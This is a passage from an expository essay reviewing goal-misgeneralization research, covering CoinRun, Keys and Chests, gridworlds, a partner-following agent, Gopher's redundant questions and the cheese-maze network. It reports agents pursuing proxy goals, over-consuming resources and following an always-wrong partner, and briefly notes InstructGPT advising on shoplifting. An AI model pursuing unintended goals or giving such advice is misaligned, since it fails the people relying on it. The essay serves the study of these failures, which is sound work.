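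When the coin was elsewhere, the critic mostly stopped assigning it a high value. Hilton cautioned in a comment on the post that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so unfamiliar graphics may explain part of the change. But Hilton was certain that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, not the coin. The later test with the permeable wall showed that even this description, which everyone in the discussion found obvious, needed correcting.

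### Whether the agent noticed the coin

The agent may have been doing more than moving right. Langosco and colleagues also tested it with an invisible coin, which it missed more often than the visible one. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have influenced its route somewhat, which wouldn't have happened if the agent only moved right.

Shah and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*. They used another training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and they averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the researchers concluded that the agents hit coins only by chance. How strongly agents were drawn to the coin could depend on the algorithm, or could vary from one trained agent to another. Either way, the attraction was too weak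 to make "fetch the coin" a good prediction for any of them.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with PPO on ordinary levels and let it hand over control to an expert agent whenever it was unsure what to do. In 1,000 levels with displaced coins, it handed over control mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Handing over at random moments worked better, so the agent's uncertainty gave no useful warning that it was about to do the wrong thing.

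Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate program, directly on the altered levels, to decide when to call the expert. When this program received the raw game image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal representation of the image, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. It apparently could not detect the coin from that representation and seemed to be reacting to ledges instead.

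Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. That is hard to reconcile with the difference between visible and invisible coins, unless the agent represents the coin faintly and the program did not use that information. The finding is useful to a forecaster either way. If an agent does not represent the coin, a description of its goal that mentions the coin is unlikely to predict much.

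### Changing a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post observed that even 2% cut how often the agent ran to the end without the coin to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose, and guessed that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough without teaching it what to do instead.

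As with the mouse and the cheese, the outcome depends on whether pursuing the proxy loses more reward than the errors that remain after training. If a right-moving agent misses about 41% of displaced coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, then displacing the coin in 2% of levels loses it about 0.8% of the available reward. Hilton and colleagues' well-trained agent failed about one ordinary level in 200, or 0.5%, so the loss from pursuing the proxy was probably somewhat larger than the loss from remaining errors. These figures come from different agents, so they show only that this difference could explain the result.

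Changing 2% of levels will not necessarily be enough in other environments. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes, ordinary training still failed when a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Shah and colleagues tried a different change in CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. Their agents then went for coins anywhere in a level, even outside that section.

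In ordinary levels, the agent trained with no displaced coins would behave much like the one trained with 2% displaced coins. An observer who learned "move right" from one and applied it to the other would often be wrong. Knowing how each agent was trained would help, and Brown and Young start their predictions from that information.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent to pursue the right goal without displacing any coins in the original training. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, used unrewarded images from 50 altered levels to produce two reward functions that fitted the training record, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent got it in 59.13%, but the comparison is uneven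 because only the ACE agent had extra practice on the altered levels. The two reward functions are more interesting here than the scores, because an observer who had them could have said before the test which two things the ordinary agent might do, though not which of them it would do.

### A hazard list for CoinRun

The original agent would have passed a check for sabotage and deception. A list of hazards specific to this game would be more relevant, and could include falling into lava, running into enemies and hitting saws. The agent would have done well on that list too, because it could still avoid those hazards when the coin moved.

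A tester could add "ignores the coin" to the list, but the agent collects nearly every coin in ordinary levels, so the tester would miss the failure unless they also thought to move the coin. Moving it would expose the failure and could keep a bad coin-collector out of use. The tester still wouldn't know where the agent was going instead, or what it would do at a wall it could walk through.

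## Agents that collected keys and shields or followed a misleading partner

Moving right in CoinRun earned nothing by itself, but it led to the coin. Agents can also learn to pursue a step that the task requires but doesn't reward. In the maze game Keys and Chests, the agent picks up keys by walking over them, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019 and predicted that an agent trained in mazes with many chests and few keys would learn to collect keys. Barnett expected the agent to spend all its time on keys and earn nothing if it was then moved to mazes with many keys and few chests.

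jbkjr and Langosco reported the first test in 2021, and Langosco and colleagues included it in their 2022 paper. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to pick up every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no chest to open. Barnett was therefore right about the surplus keys but wrong about the extent of the failure, because the agent still opened chests.

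### Keys with nothing left to open

In a maze with $K$ keys and $C$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests. Keys were scarcer in training, so the limit was $K$ and each extra key let the agent open another chest. In the test mazes the limit was $C$, and keys beyond that number were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

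Gathering all the keys first only slightly reduces the agent's discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%. The game also displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures, which reduced its reward more because it left chests unopened.

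Few people who knew the agent's goal was to collect keys would have predicted this, since it already had those keys. "Go to anything that looks like a key" would have been a better description. Chests were everywhere in training, so keys probably never stayed in the inventory for long, and the agent had little practice at ignoring them there.

Langosco and colleagues chose the description "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". A commenter on the 2021 post proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Both descriptions predict that the agent will collect more keys than it needs, but only the second predicts that it will then reliably open all the chests. The commenter asked whether the agent did this when it wasn't chasing the keys in its inventory. The 2022 paper describes the key-gathering as routine but doesn't report how many surplus keys the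 agent collected or how many chests it left unopened, so it doesn't settle the question.

The language model GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker attraction to keys. In another of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door blocked its way to the marked square, and it fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move, but 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Expecting the model to go for the key would therefore have predicted whole runs poorly but its mistakes fairly well.

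A faulty reward can also make an agent stop at a step that was only a means to the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to get to a key, but the learned function gave reward for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Someone who inspected that reward function might have foreseen the problem. The reward in Keys and Chests was correct, and inspecting it would have suggested only that the agent would open chests.

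### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built several of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* themselves. One is Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

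The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained for 25 steps had little practice without them. In the longer test, agents often destroyed all the monsters, and those trained for 25 steps then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. The agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

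Someone who knew how the first group had trained could have predicted that the agents would collect too many shields and eat too few apples. But they still ate apples, and they collected fewer shields than an agent that cared only about shields would have. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to preferring them always, and place the agents in the middle. An agent anywhere on this spectrum could do well in a 25-step episode, so nobody could tell from good training results how strongly an agent would prefer shields later, even though training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields.

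The middle position may describe the group better than it describes any single agent. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and worst, and averaged the other eight. Four agents that strongly pursued shields and four that did not pursue them could have produced a similar average. However, Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. The researchers often could not explain which goal an agent chose.

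Shah and colleagues also predicted the surplus shields in advance, but they adjusted the game until the effect was clear. In an early version, agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For one of these, the researchers guessed that a language model summarizing news articles might learn that stating facts was important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behavior was too strange overall for them to attribute a goal to it.

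We therefore can't use the published examples to estimate how often such forecasts succeed. *Goal Misgeneralization* warns that many of its cases were deliberate demonstrations and give little information about how likely the failure is in practice.

### Felling every tree

In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, and its own progress creates the unfamiliar situation. A 10-by-10 grid holds up to ten trees, and the agent earns +1 for each one it fells. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. If there are $n$ trees, with $n$ below ten, the chance that a new one appears in the next step is

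$$r(n) = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

This gives a chance of about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. With no trees, the chance is one in a million, so an agent that fells the last tree waits a million steps on average for another.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled a tree, so the grid was usually full and getting better at felling always increased its reward. These rewards were consistent with both "fell trees sustainably" and "fell trees as fast as possible", because the agent was too unskilled for the difference to matter. Then it became skilled enough to clear the grid. Shah and colleagues were running 256 copies of the environment at once, and most of the copies lost all their trees. Reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to fell trees sustainably.

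To follow this change, the researchers measured the agent's "affinity" for trees at each value of $n$:

$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the agent's total reward in a 200-step test where felled trees reappear immediately, and the other two terms are the totals for a random policy and for one that always goes for trees. An affinity of 0 matches random movement, and an affinity of 1 matches felling trees as fast as possible. Around the time of the collapse, affinity was clearly above 0 even with one to three trees left. By the end, it was near 0 for up to six trees and rose sharply at seven. The grids usually kept between six and nine trees.

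The goal "fell trees as fast as possible" was enough to predict that the agent would overuse the trees. Predicting how long the trees would last also required the growth rule and something like the affinity scores. The growth rule also determined whether the agent could recover. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and the grid stayed bare forever.

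This agent may have had the wrong goal, or it may not have known what would happen once it cut down the last tree. Shah and colleagues credit it with the ability to cut down trees at a given speed, which supports their view that it had the skill and misused it. But it needed a long period without trees to learn when to slow down, so the failure could also be a gap in its knowledge. Either way, an observer who knew the growth rule and saw the agent getting faster could have predicted the collapse.

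### Following a partner that was always wrong

A proxy goal can also look harmless. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from others in a simulated 3D landscape. The agent has to visit colored spheres in a circular order that it doesn't know at the start. It gains 1 point for the first sphere and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, an order chosen at random has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

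During training, the agent often had an expert partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. Following the bot earned no reward in itself, although a separate part of the training encouraged the agent to track the bot's position. The bot sometimes disappeared, so the agent had to remember the route.

Each circuit gives the same reward in either direction. An agent that worked out the order alone, with no preference for one direction, would match the bot's direction about half the time. The trained agent matched it in every completed circuit across 1,000 trials, which is very strong evidence that it copied the bot. But because both directions were correct, the trials could not show whether the agent had learned to follow its partner always or only when the partner was right.

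A wrong demonstration could distinguish them. When the bot took an incorrect route, the agent followed it and repeated the mistake after the bot had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues found this unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

Shah and colleagues later paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Across 100 tests, the agent kept following its partner and on average scored far below a random policy. Following the anti-expert through ten spheres earns one point for the first sphere and loses one for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

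The earlier study had already shown the agent following a wrong route, so anyone who had read it could have predicted the result with the anti-expert and even estimated the score from the anti-expert's route. The estimate was possible because "follow your partner" specifies nearly everything the agent does while the partner is there. "Collect shields" allowed no such estimate, because an agent can trade shields off against apples to any degree. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, add that they had not designed this failure, which makes it harder to argue that researchers adjusted the environment until their forecast came true.

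The forecast failed when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, because the agent then got stuck near the top of the map.

The goal "follow your partner" also doesn't specify what the agent does after the partner leaves. Bhoopchand and colleagues could not tell whether the agent remembered a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggested moving the spheres when the partner leaves but keeping their order. An agent that had memorized a path would go to the spheres' old locations, while one that had memorized the order would find the spheres in their new locations.

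It is also unclear whether the agent could have done the intended task with a bad partner. It could not solve the task alone. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later version of the study, reports that an agent trained without any expert learned to avoid the spheres. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal, so this case may not fully satisfy it. However, the agent could have done better than −8 by standing still.

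Bhoopchand and colleagues trained another agent only in small, flat worlds with four spheres. It also learned to follow the bot first, but with more training it learned to find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the bot. The main agent, whose worlds they kept making harder, never reached this stage. An observer who saw both agents while they were still following their partners could not have predicted which one would become independent without knowing about their later training.

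### Asking "What's 6?"

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, learned an unnecessary habit from only ten examples. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt about a computer that evaluates expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Every example contained exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each before giving the answer. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the answer when it knows the values of all the variables.

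Gopher generally produced the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also produced a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied that it was 6, it gave the answer 8.

Shah and colleagues had suspected that a system that needs to gather information for a task might learn to gather it for its own sake. They designed the arithmetic task around this idea, and it worked immediately. This is the clearest successful prediction among their examples. They tried 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns and reported that the model always asked at least one question before answering.

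The tests with other numbers of unknowns helped narrow down the goal. "Ask two questions, then answer" fits all ten examples, but it wrongly predicts two questions when there is one unknown. "Ask at least one question, then answer" predicts the right behavior in every test, but it doesn't predict which number the model will ask about. Gopher asked about the 8 when given 9 − 8 and about the 2 when given −5 + 2.

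We could describe the same behavior without mentioning a goal. The computer's first reply in every example was a question, so a model that continues patterns would probably start with one. Calling the pattern a goal leads to the same forecast, so it doesn't make the next reply any easier to predict.

### What a hazard list would have caught

No plausible hazard list would include "follows its partner" or "asks a question first". Both are usually good habits, and a list broad enough to include them would have to include almost everything a system does. But a tester might well have listed a more general hazard.

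For each behavior, the table lists a plausible item of this kind and the likely result of a check that used only situations like those in training.

| Behavior | Nearest plausible item | Likely result under training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting surplus keys or shields | Acquires more resources than it needs | Pass, because keys were scarce and monsters were present |
| Felling every tree | Uses up a resource beyond recovery | Pass, as long as the agent was too clumsy to clear the grid |
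| Following the anti-expert | Lets another agent lead it into harm | Pass, because every partner was an expert |
| Asking "What's 6?" | None | Pass, because every example called for questions |

A tester could have caught the first three failures, but only by thinking to add spare keys, wait for the agent to improve, or introduce a bad partner. The tree-feller shows that an agent that passes a test early in training can fail it later because it has become better at its task. Missing Gopher's habit of asking redundant questions would matter much less, since answering one takes little of the user's time.

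A hazard list would have done much better with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested choosing a less busy part of the store and switching bar codes, among other things. Helping with crime is an obvious item for such a list, and a single question like this would have exposed the problem.

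Shah and colleagues present InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that its training consisted mostly of harmless questions, so "give an informative answer" earned the same ratings as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the raters scored advice on stealing highly, the model did what its training rewarded, and the problem was faulty ratings rather than goal misgeneralization.

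One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about whether the harmful answers were better. Nobody knows whether they would have preferred a polite refusal, so either the model misgeneralized or the ratings were at fault. An observer would expect more harmful advice in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model misgeneralized, its developers should add more harmful questions to the training. If the ratings were at fault, adding questions would only reinforce the behavior until the developers changed their instructions to the raters.

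## The maze agent whose behavior no single goal predicted

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent like the mouse that might learn either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner." The agent, drawn as a mouse, was trained in randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained more agents on mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a square region at the top right, varying its width from 1 to 16 squares. The wider the region, the more often the agent found cheese placed at random in the whole maze. The researchers were mildly surprised that agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. But when the region is five squares wide, a mouse that stops at the corner square usually misses the cheese, so "go to the corner" no longer fits the training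 record.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with the five-by-five region in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it takes an image of the whole maze as input at every step. The mazes are 3 to 25 squares across, and exactly one route connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

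When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the same network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In one maze, it was three squares from the cheese but continued to the corner. In others, it settled well below the corner. The team first dismissed these last cases as exceptions, then decided that "get the cheese" and "go to the top right" didn't fully describe what the network pursued.

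### What readers expected

Before publishing any results, Alex Turner, who led the project, described the network's training and asked readers to predict how the mouse would behave when the cheese was elsewhere. He posted the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under his forum handle, TurnTrout.

One reader expected the mouse to generally head for the top right but turn toward the cheese once it was within a straight-line distance of about five squares. This reader had already discussed some results with the team, so the guess wasn't made entirely in advance. Another thought the mouse would take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes and visit the top-right region first in very large ones. A third expected it to take the cheese if the maze was small or the cheese was in the top-right quadrant, and to wander if the cheese was in the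 top-left or bottom-right corner.

The second of these readers also made a testable forecast, a 75% chance that the mouse would find cheese in the top-left and bottom-right of very large mazes less than a third of the time. When the results came out, the reader asked for the actual figure, and Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to all the questions.

The questionnaire also asked readers to divide their credence among a single objective that the network plans for, several goals that different contexts activate, and something weirder. Three readers gave the single objective 0.5%, 10% and 10%. Another reader, who had worked on a related maze game, gave it 80%. The low figures look more accurate in hindsight, but two of the three readers who gave them put most of their credence on "something weirder", which is hard to prove wrong.

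### The square where the routes split

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and the mouse's behavior is easy to predict. The other mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, so a mouse seeking the cheese makes a different move from one seeking the corner.

Turner and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in mazes with a decision square. After watching videos of it, they suspected that three things mattered: how close the decision square was to the cheese, how close it was to the corner, and how close the cheese was to the corner. They measured each of these in several ways and fitted a logistic regression, which turns measurements $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into a probability $p$ of reaching the cheese:

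$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots$$

A negative $b_1$ means the mouse reaches the cheese less often as $x_1$ grows. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 8,000 mazes and checked the predictions on 2,000 others. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" was right that often. A regression on four distances was right 83.3% of the time, which removes almost half of the errors from always guessing "cheese".

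*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same network, reports a more careful analysis. The team ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the corner region. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of these mazes, and a regression on three distances was right in 82.4%.

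One reader of the questionnaire had estimated the probability that each distance mattered with the others held fixed, so we can compare those forecasts with the regression results.

| The mouse takes the cheese more often when | Reader's probability | Regression results |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese is nearer the corner in a straight line | 90% | Yes, and this is the strongest effect |
| The cheese is fewer steps from the decision square | 73% | Yes |
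| The cheese is nearer the decision square in a straight line | 70% | Probably, but the effect is weak |
| The decision square is nearer the corner region in a straight line | 40% | No; the first regression showed the opposite |
| The cheese is fewer steps from the corner | 92% | No, once the regression includes the other distances |

This is a respectable record, and on the fourth row the reader did better than the researchers, who had expected the opposite effect.

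The regression forecasts behavior in the sense that its accuracy was measured on mazes not used to fit it. Some of its errors are unavoidable because the mouse chooses its moves partly at random. But the coefficients came from thousands of mazes with the cheese outside the corner region. Someone who had only the training mazes could have said that the mouse might go to the cheese or to the corner, but could not have worked out how the choice depended on distance.

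Even a safety tester who thought to move the cheese could have missed the problem, because the mouse still succeeded in 69.1% of those mazes. At that rate, it would pass three of them in a row about a third of the time.

### Steps and straight lines

Suppose the mouse had two goals of fixed value, with the cheese worth $C$ and the corner worth $K$, and discounted both by a factor $\gamma$ for every step it had to walk. If the cheese is $s_c$ steps from the decision square and the corner is $s_k$ steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

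$$C\gamma^{s_c} > K\gamma^{s_k}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s_c - s_k < \frac{\ln(C/K)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

Langosco and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.999$, so a mouse that valued the cheese 2% more than the corner would go for the cheese unless it was at least 20 steps farther away than the corner. The mouse should count walking distance, not straight-line distance. If cheese behind a wall is two squares away in the picture but forty steps away on foot, the mouse should treat it as forty steps away.

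In the regression, however, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seemed to matter even with the number of steps held fixed. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began, so the effect, if real, counts as a successful advance prediction. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby in the picture activates the mouse's pursuit of it. If so, the mouse does not trade off the cheese against the corner at a fixed rate, and an observer who knew how much it valued each and the length of every route would still sometimes predict the wrong turn.

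Another possible explanation is that the mouse has two fixed goals but estimates distances badly. The number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it have a correlation of 0.886 in these mazes, so a network that estimated path length partly from straight-line distance would usually be about right. Its behavior would then depend on straight-line distance even if its goals stayed the same from maze to maze.

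Bad estimates don't so easily explain why the cheese's distance from the corner affects whether the mouse goes to it. Turner and colleagues describe two mazes in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from it. The second piece of cheese was closer to the mouse, both along the path and in the image. I would expect a mouse that placed a fixed value on cheese to do the reverse.

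### How far to trust the distances

A commenter on Turner and colleagues' study warned that when measurements are strongly correlated, even the sign of a regression coefficient can be misleading. In response, the team refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only three distances had coefficients that kept the same sign in every split: the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner, its straight-line distance from the decision square, and its distance from the decision square in steps.

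The evidence for those three varies in strength. Dropping the cheese's distance from the corner lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, but dropping the steps to the cheese lowers it only to 81.9%, and dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues give further evidence for the steps with a pair of mazes in which the straight-line distances are the same but a longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse far less likely to pursue it.

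The straight-line effect has no such backing, and it didn't fully replicate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance didn't improve the predictions in some regressions. Mini and colleagues also ran the analysis on 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two coefficients were negative in all 13. They are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of steps, though they suspect both are real.

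They may have dismissed another result too quickly. In the first regression, the mouse chose the cheese more often when the decision square was farther from the corner region. This puzzled them, and they later attributed it to the correlations. A different commenter thought it natural, since a mouse less inclined to walk to distant cheese should also be less inclined to walk to a distant corner.

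The later figures fit this suggestion. With only one route between any two squares, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $s_c + s_k$. If $s_c$ stays fixed, a longer route means a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. In the regression on six distances, the length of this route had a positive coefficient, as expected if the mouse weighs one walk against the other. Mini and colleagues distrusted this result because the sign was negative when they used that distance alone, but the distance alone also reflects how far away the cheese is. Part of the mouse's behavior may therefore be closer to the simple rule with two discounted goals than they allow.

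### Several goals, or a poor cheese-seeker

Turner and colleagues interpret the mouse's behavior through shard theory. According to shard theory, a trained agent has several goals, or "shards", which different contexts activate to different degrees, and an observer can predict which goal will be active from what training rewarded in similar situations. Training rewarded this mouse for reaching cheese near the corner, and cheese near the corner attracts it most.

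Edits to the network lend some support to this view. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, that track where the cheese is. Raising a single number in one of them often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, but this worked less reliably for places far from the route to the corner. A second edit made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and a third drew it toward the corner. Applying the second and third edits together produced both effects. The mouse's attraction to the cheese is therefore at least partly separate from its attraction to the corner.

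A commenter asked why the team treated such a channel as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is. Turner answered that motivation has to be built from parts like this. The question still matters for counting goals, because a mouse that wanted only cheese would also go wherever its internal map showed cheese.

In a discussion of the follow-up statistics, the main critic of the shard interpretation thought the network was too weak to support general conclusions. The critic expected that as agents became more capable, "it finds cheese" would describe them more simply and predict their behavior better than a set of competing shards. Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer.

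Turner and the critic nearly bet on DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment. The critic offered even odds that an agent trained with it on the same corner-region mazes would get displaced cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment.

The critic was right about one forecast, that the agent trained with a 15-by-15 cheese region would find the cheese more than 95% of the time. But as both of them recognized, a region that size covers all of many mazes, so the result shows the effect of more varied training rather than more capability. A more capable agent could also become very good at going to the corner region and then finding the cheese, which earns nearly full reward when the cheese is always in that region.

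Later work on the same network mostly supports the view that competing influences drive the mouse's behavior. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer, where many channels in effect push the mouse up, down, left or right. When the cheese is in the corner region, these channels point to it, and when it is elsewhere, they often point to the corner instead. The mouse goes whichever way the combined push is stronger. A commenter called this essentially shard theory, and the author, who hadn't had the theory in mind, agreed.

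*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes tests in a maze without walls. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers dropped sharply at a diagonal distance of about four squares, close to the five squares the first reader had guessed. A simple classifier could still detect the cheese from the activity of every layer it examined, so the network registers distant cheese without acting on it. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse favored the top right only near the edges and showed no clear direction in the middle. That counts against a general goal of reaching the corner, but a maze without walls is so unlike the training mazes that the unfamiliar setting may explain the mouse's behavior. The tests also can't settle the dispute about straight lines, because the two kinds of distance hardly differ without walls.

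*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a different agent, trained on Heist, the game from which Langosco and colleagues made Keys and Chests. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. It mastered the game, but when the locks were gone and it could walk straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Mastery had not made it an efficient gem-seeker, as the critic's view might suggest. But a forecaster could have used the order in which it had always collected the keys to predict its usual first move, without assuming a shifting balance of goals. The thesis covers one small network in one game, so it leaves open what a much more capable agent would do.

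## Forecasting the preferences of 298 maze agents

Observers could not tell whether the agent trained on cheese near the corner pursued an object or a place. Even when an agent clearly pursues an object, observers may not know which of the object's features matter. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not find it by always going to the same place. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

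"Go to the yellow line" described this agent well in training but didn't predict its behavior in the test, because it doesn't specify whether color or shape matters when the yellow object isn't a line. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, recall a parable by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine about the same difficulty in language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". A visiting linguist can't tell from this one example whether the word means rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit. People learning a new word for an object tend to go by its shape, whereas the maze agent apparently went by color.

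### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain this result and found a problem with the agent's images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, one to four colored pixels remained.

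An agent with no preference would therefore have seemed to favor the gem. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and otherwise ends up at either with equal probability. It would then reach the gem about 65% of the time. A rate of 89% over 102 trials is still too high to explain by chance, but the preference was weaker evidence about color than it first appeared.

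Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, which kept both objects visible. The first agent they trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Training now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

### Color channels and random seeds

The agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. It earns the same reward whichever it uses.

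In the test, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects and can choose by shape.

The results broadly fit this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. A prediction based on the first test, that these agents put color before shape, would have been wrong about many of them in the second.

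The researchers then trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Both lines have the right shape, so the choice indicates which color channel an agent uses. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. In a regression, this choice explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Though it is a strange goal to attribute to an agent, "go to whatever is bright in the green channel" carried over between tests better than "go to yellow things" did.

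Color didn't explain every agent's preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have counted for more than color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only one color channel contains the goal. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

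Of 512 agents trained on a white line with different seeds, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A tester who picked 100 of the 512 at random would miss it about 80% of the time. Ruling out a hazard, like identifying a goal, therefore supports predictions only about the agent tested. If the developers retrain with the same code and a new seed, they may get an agent with a different goal.

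### Choices between 24 objects

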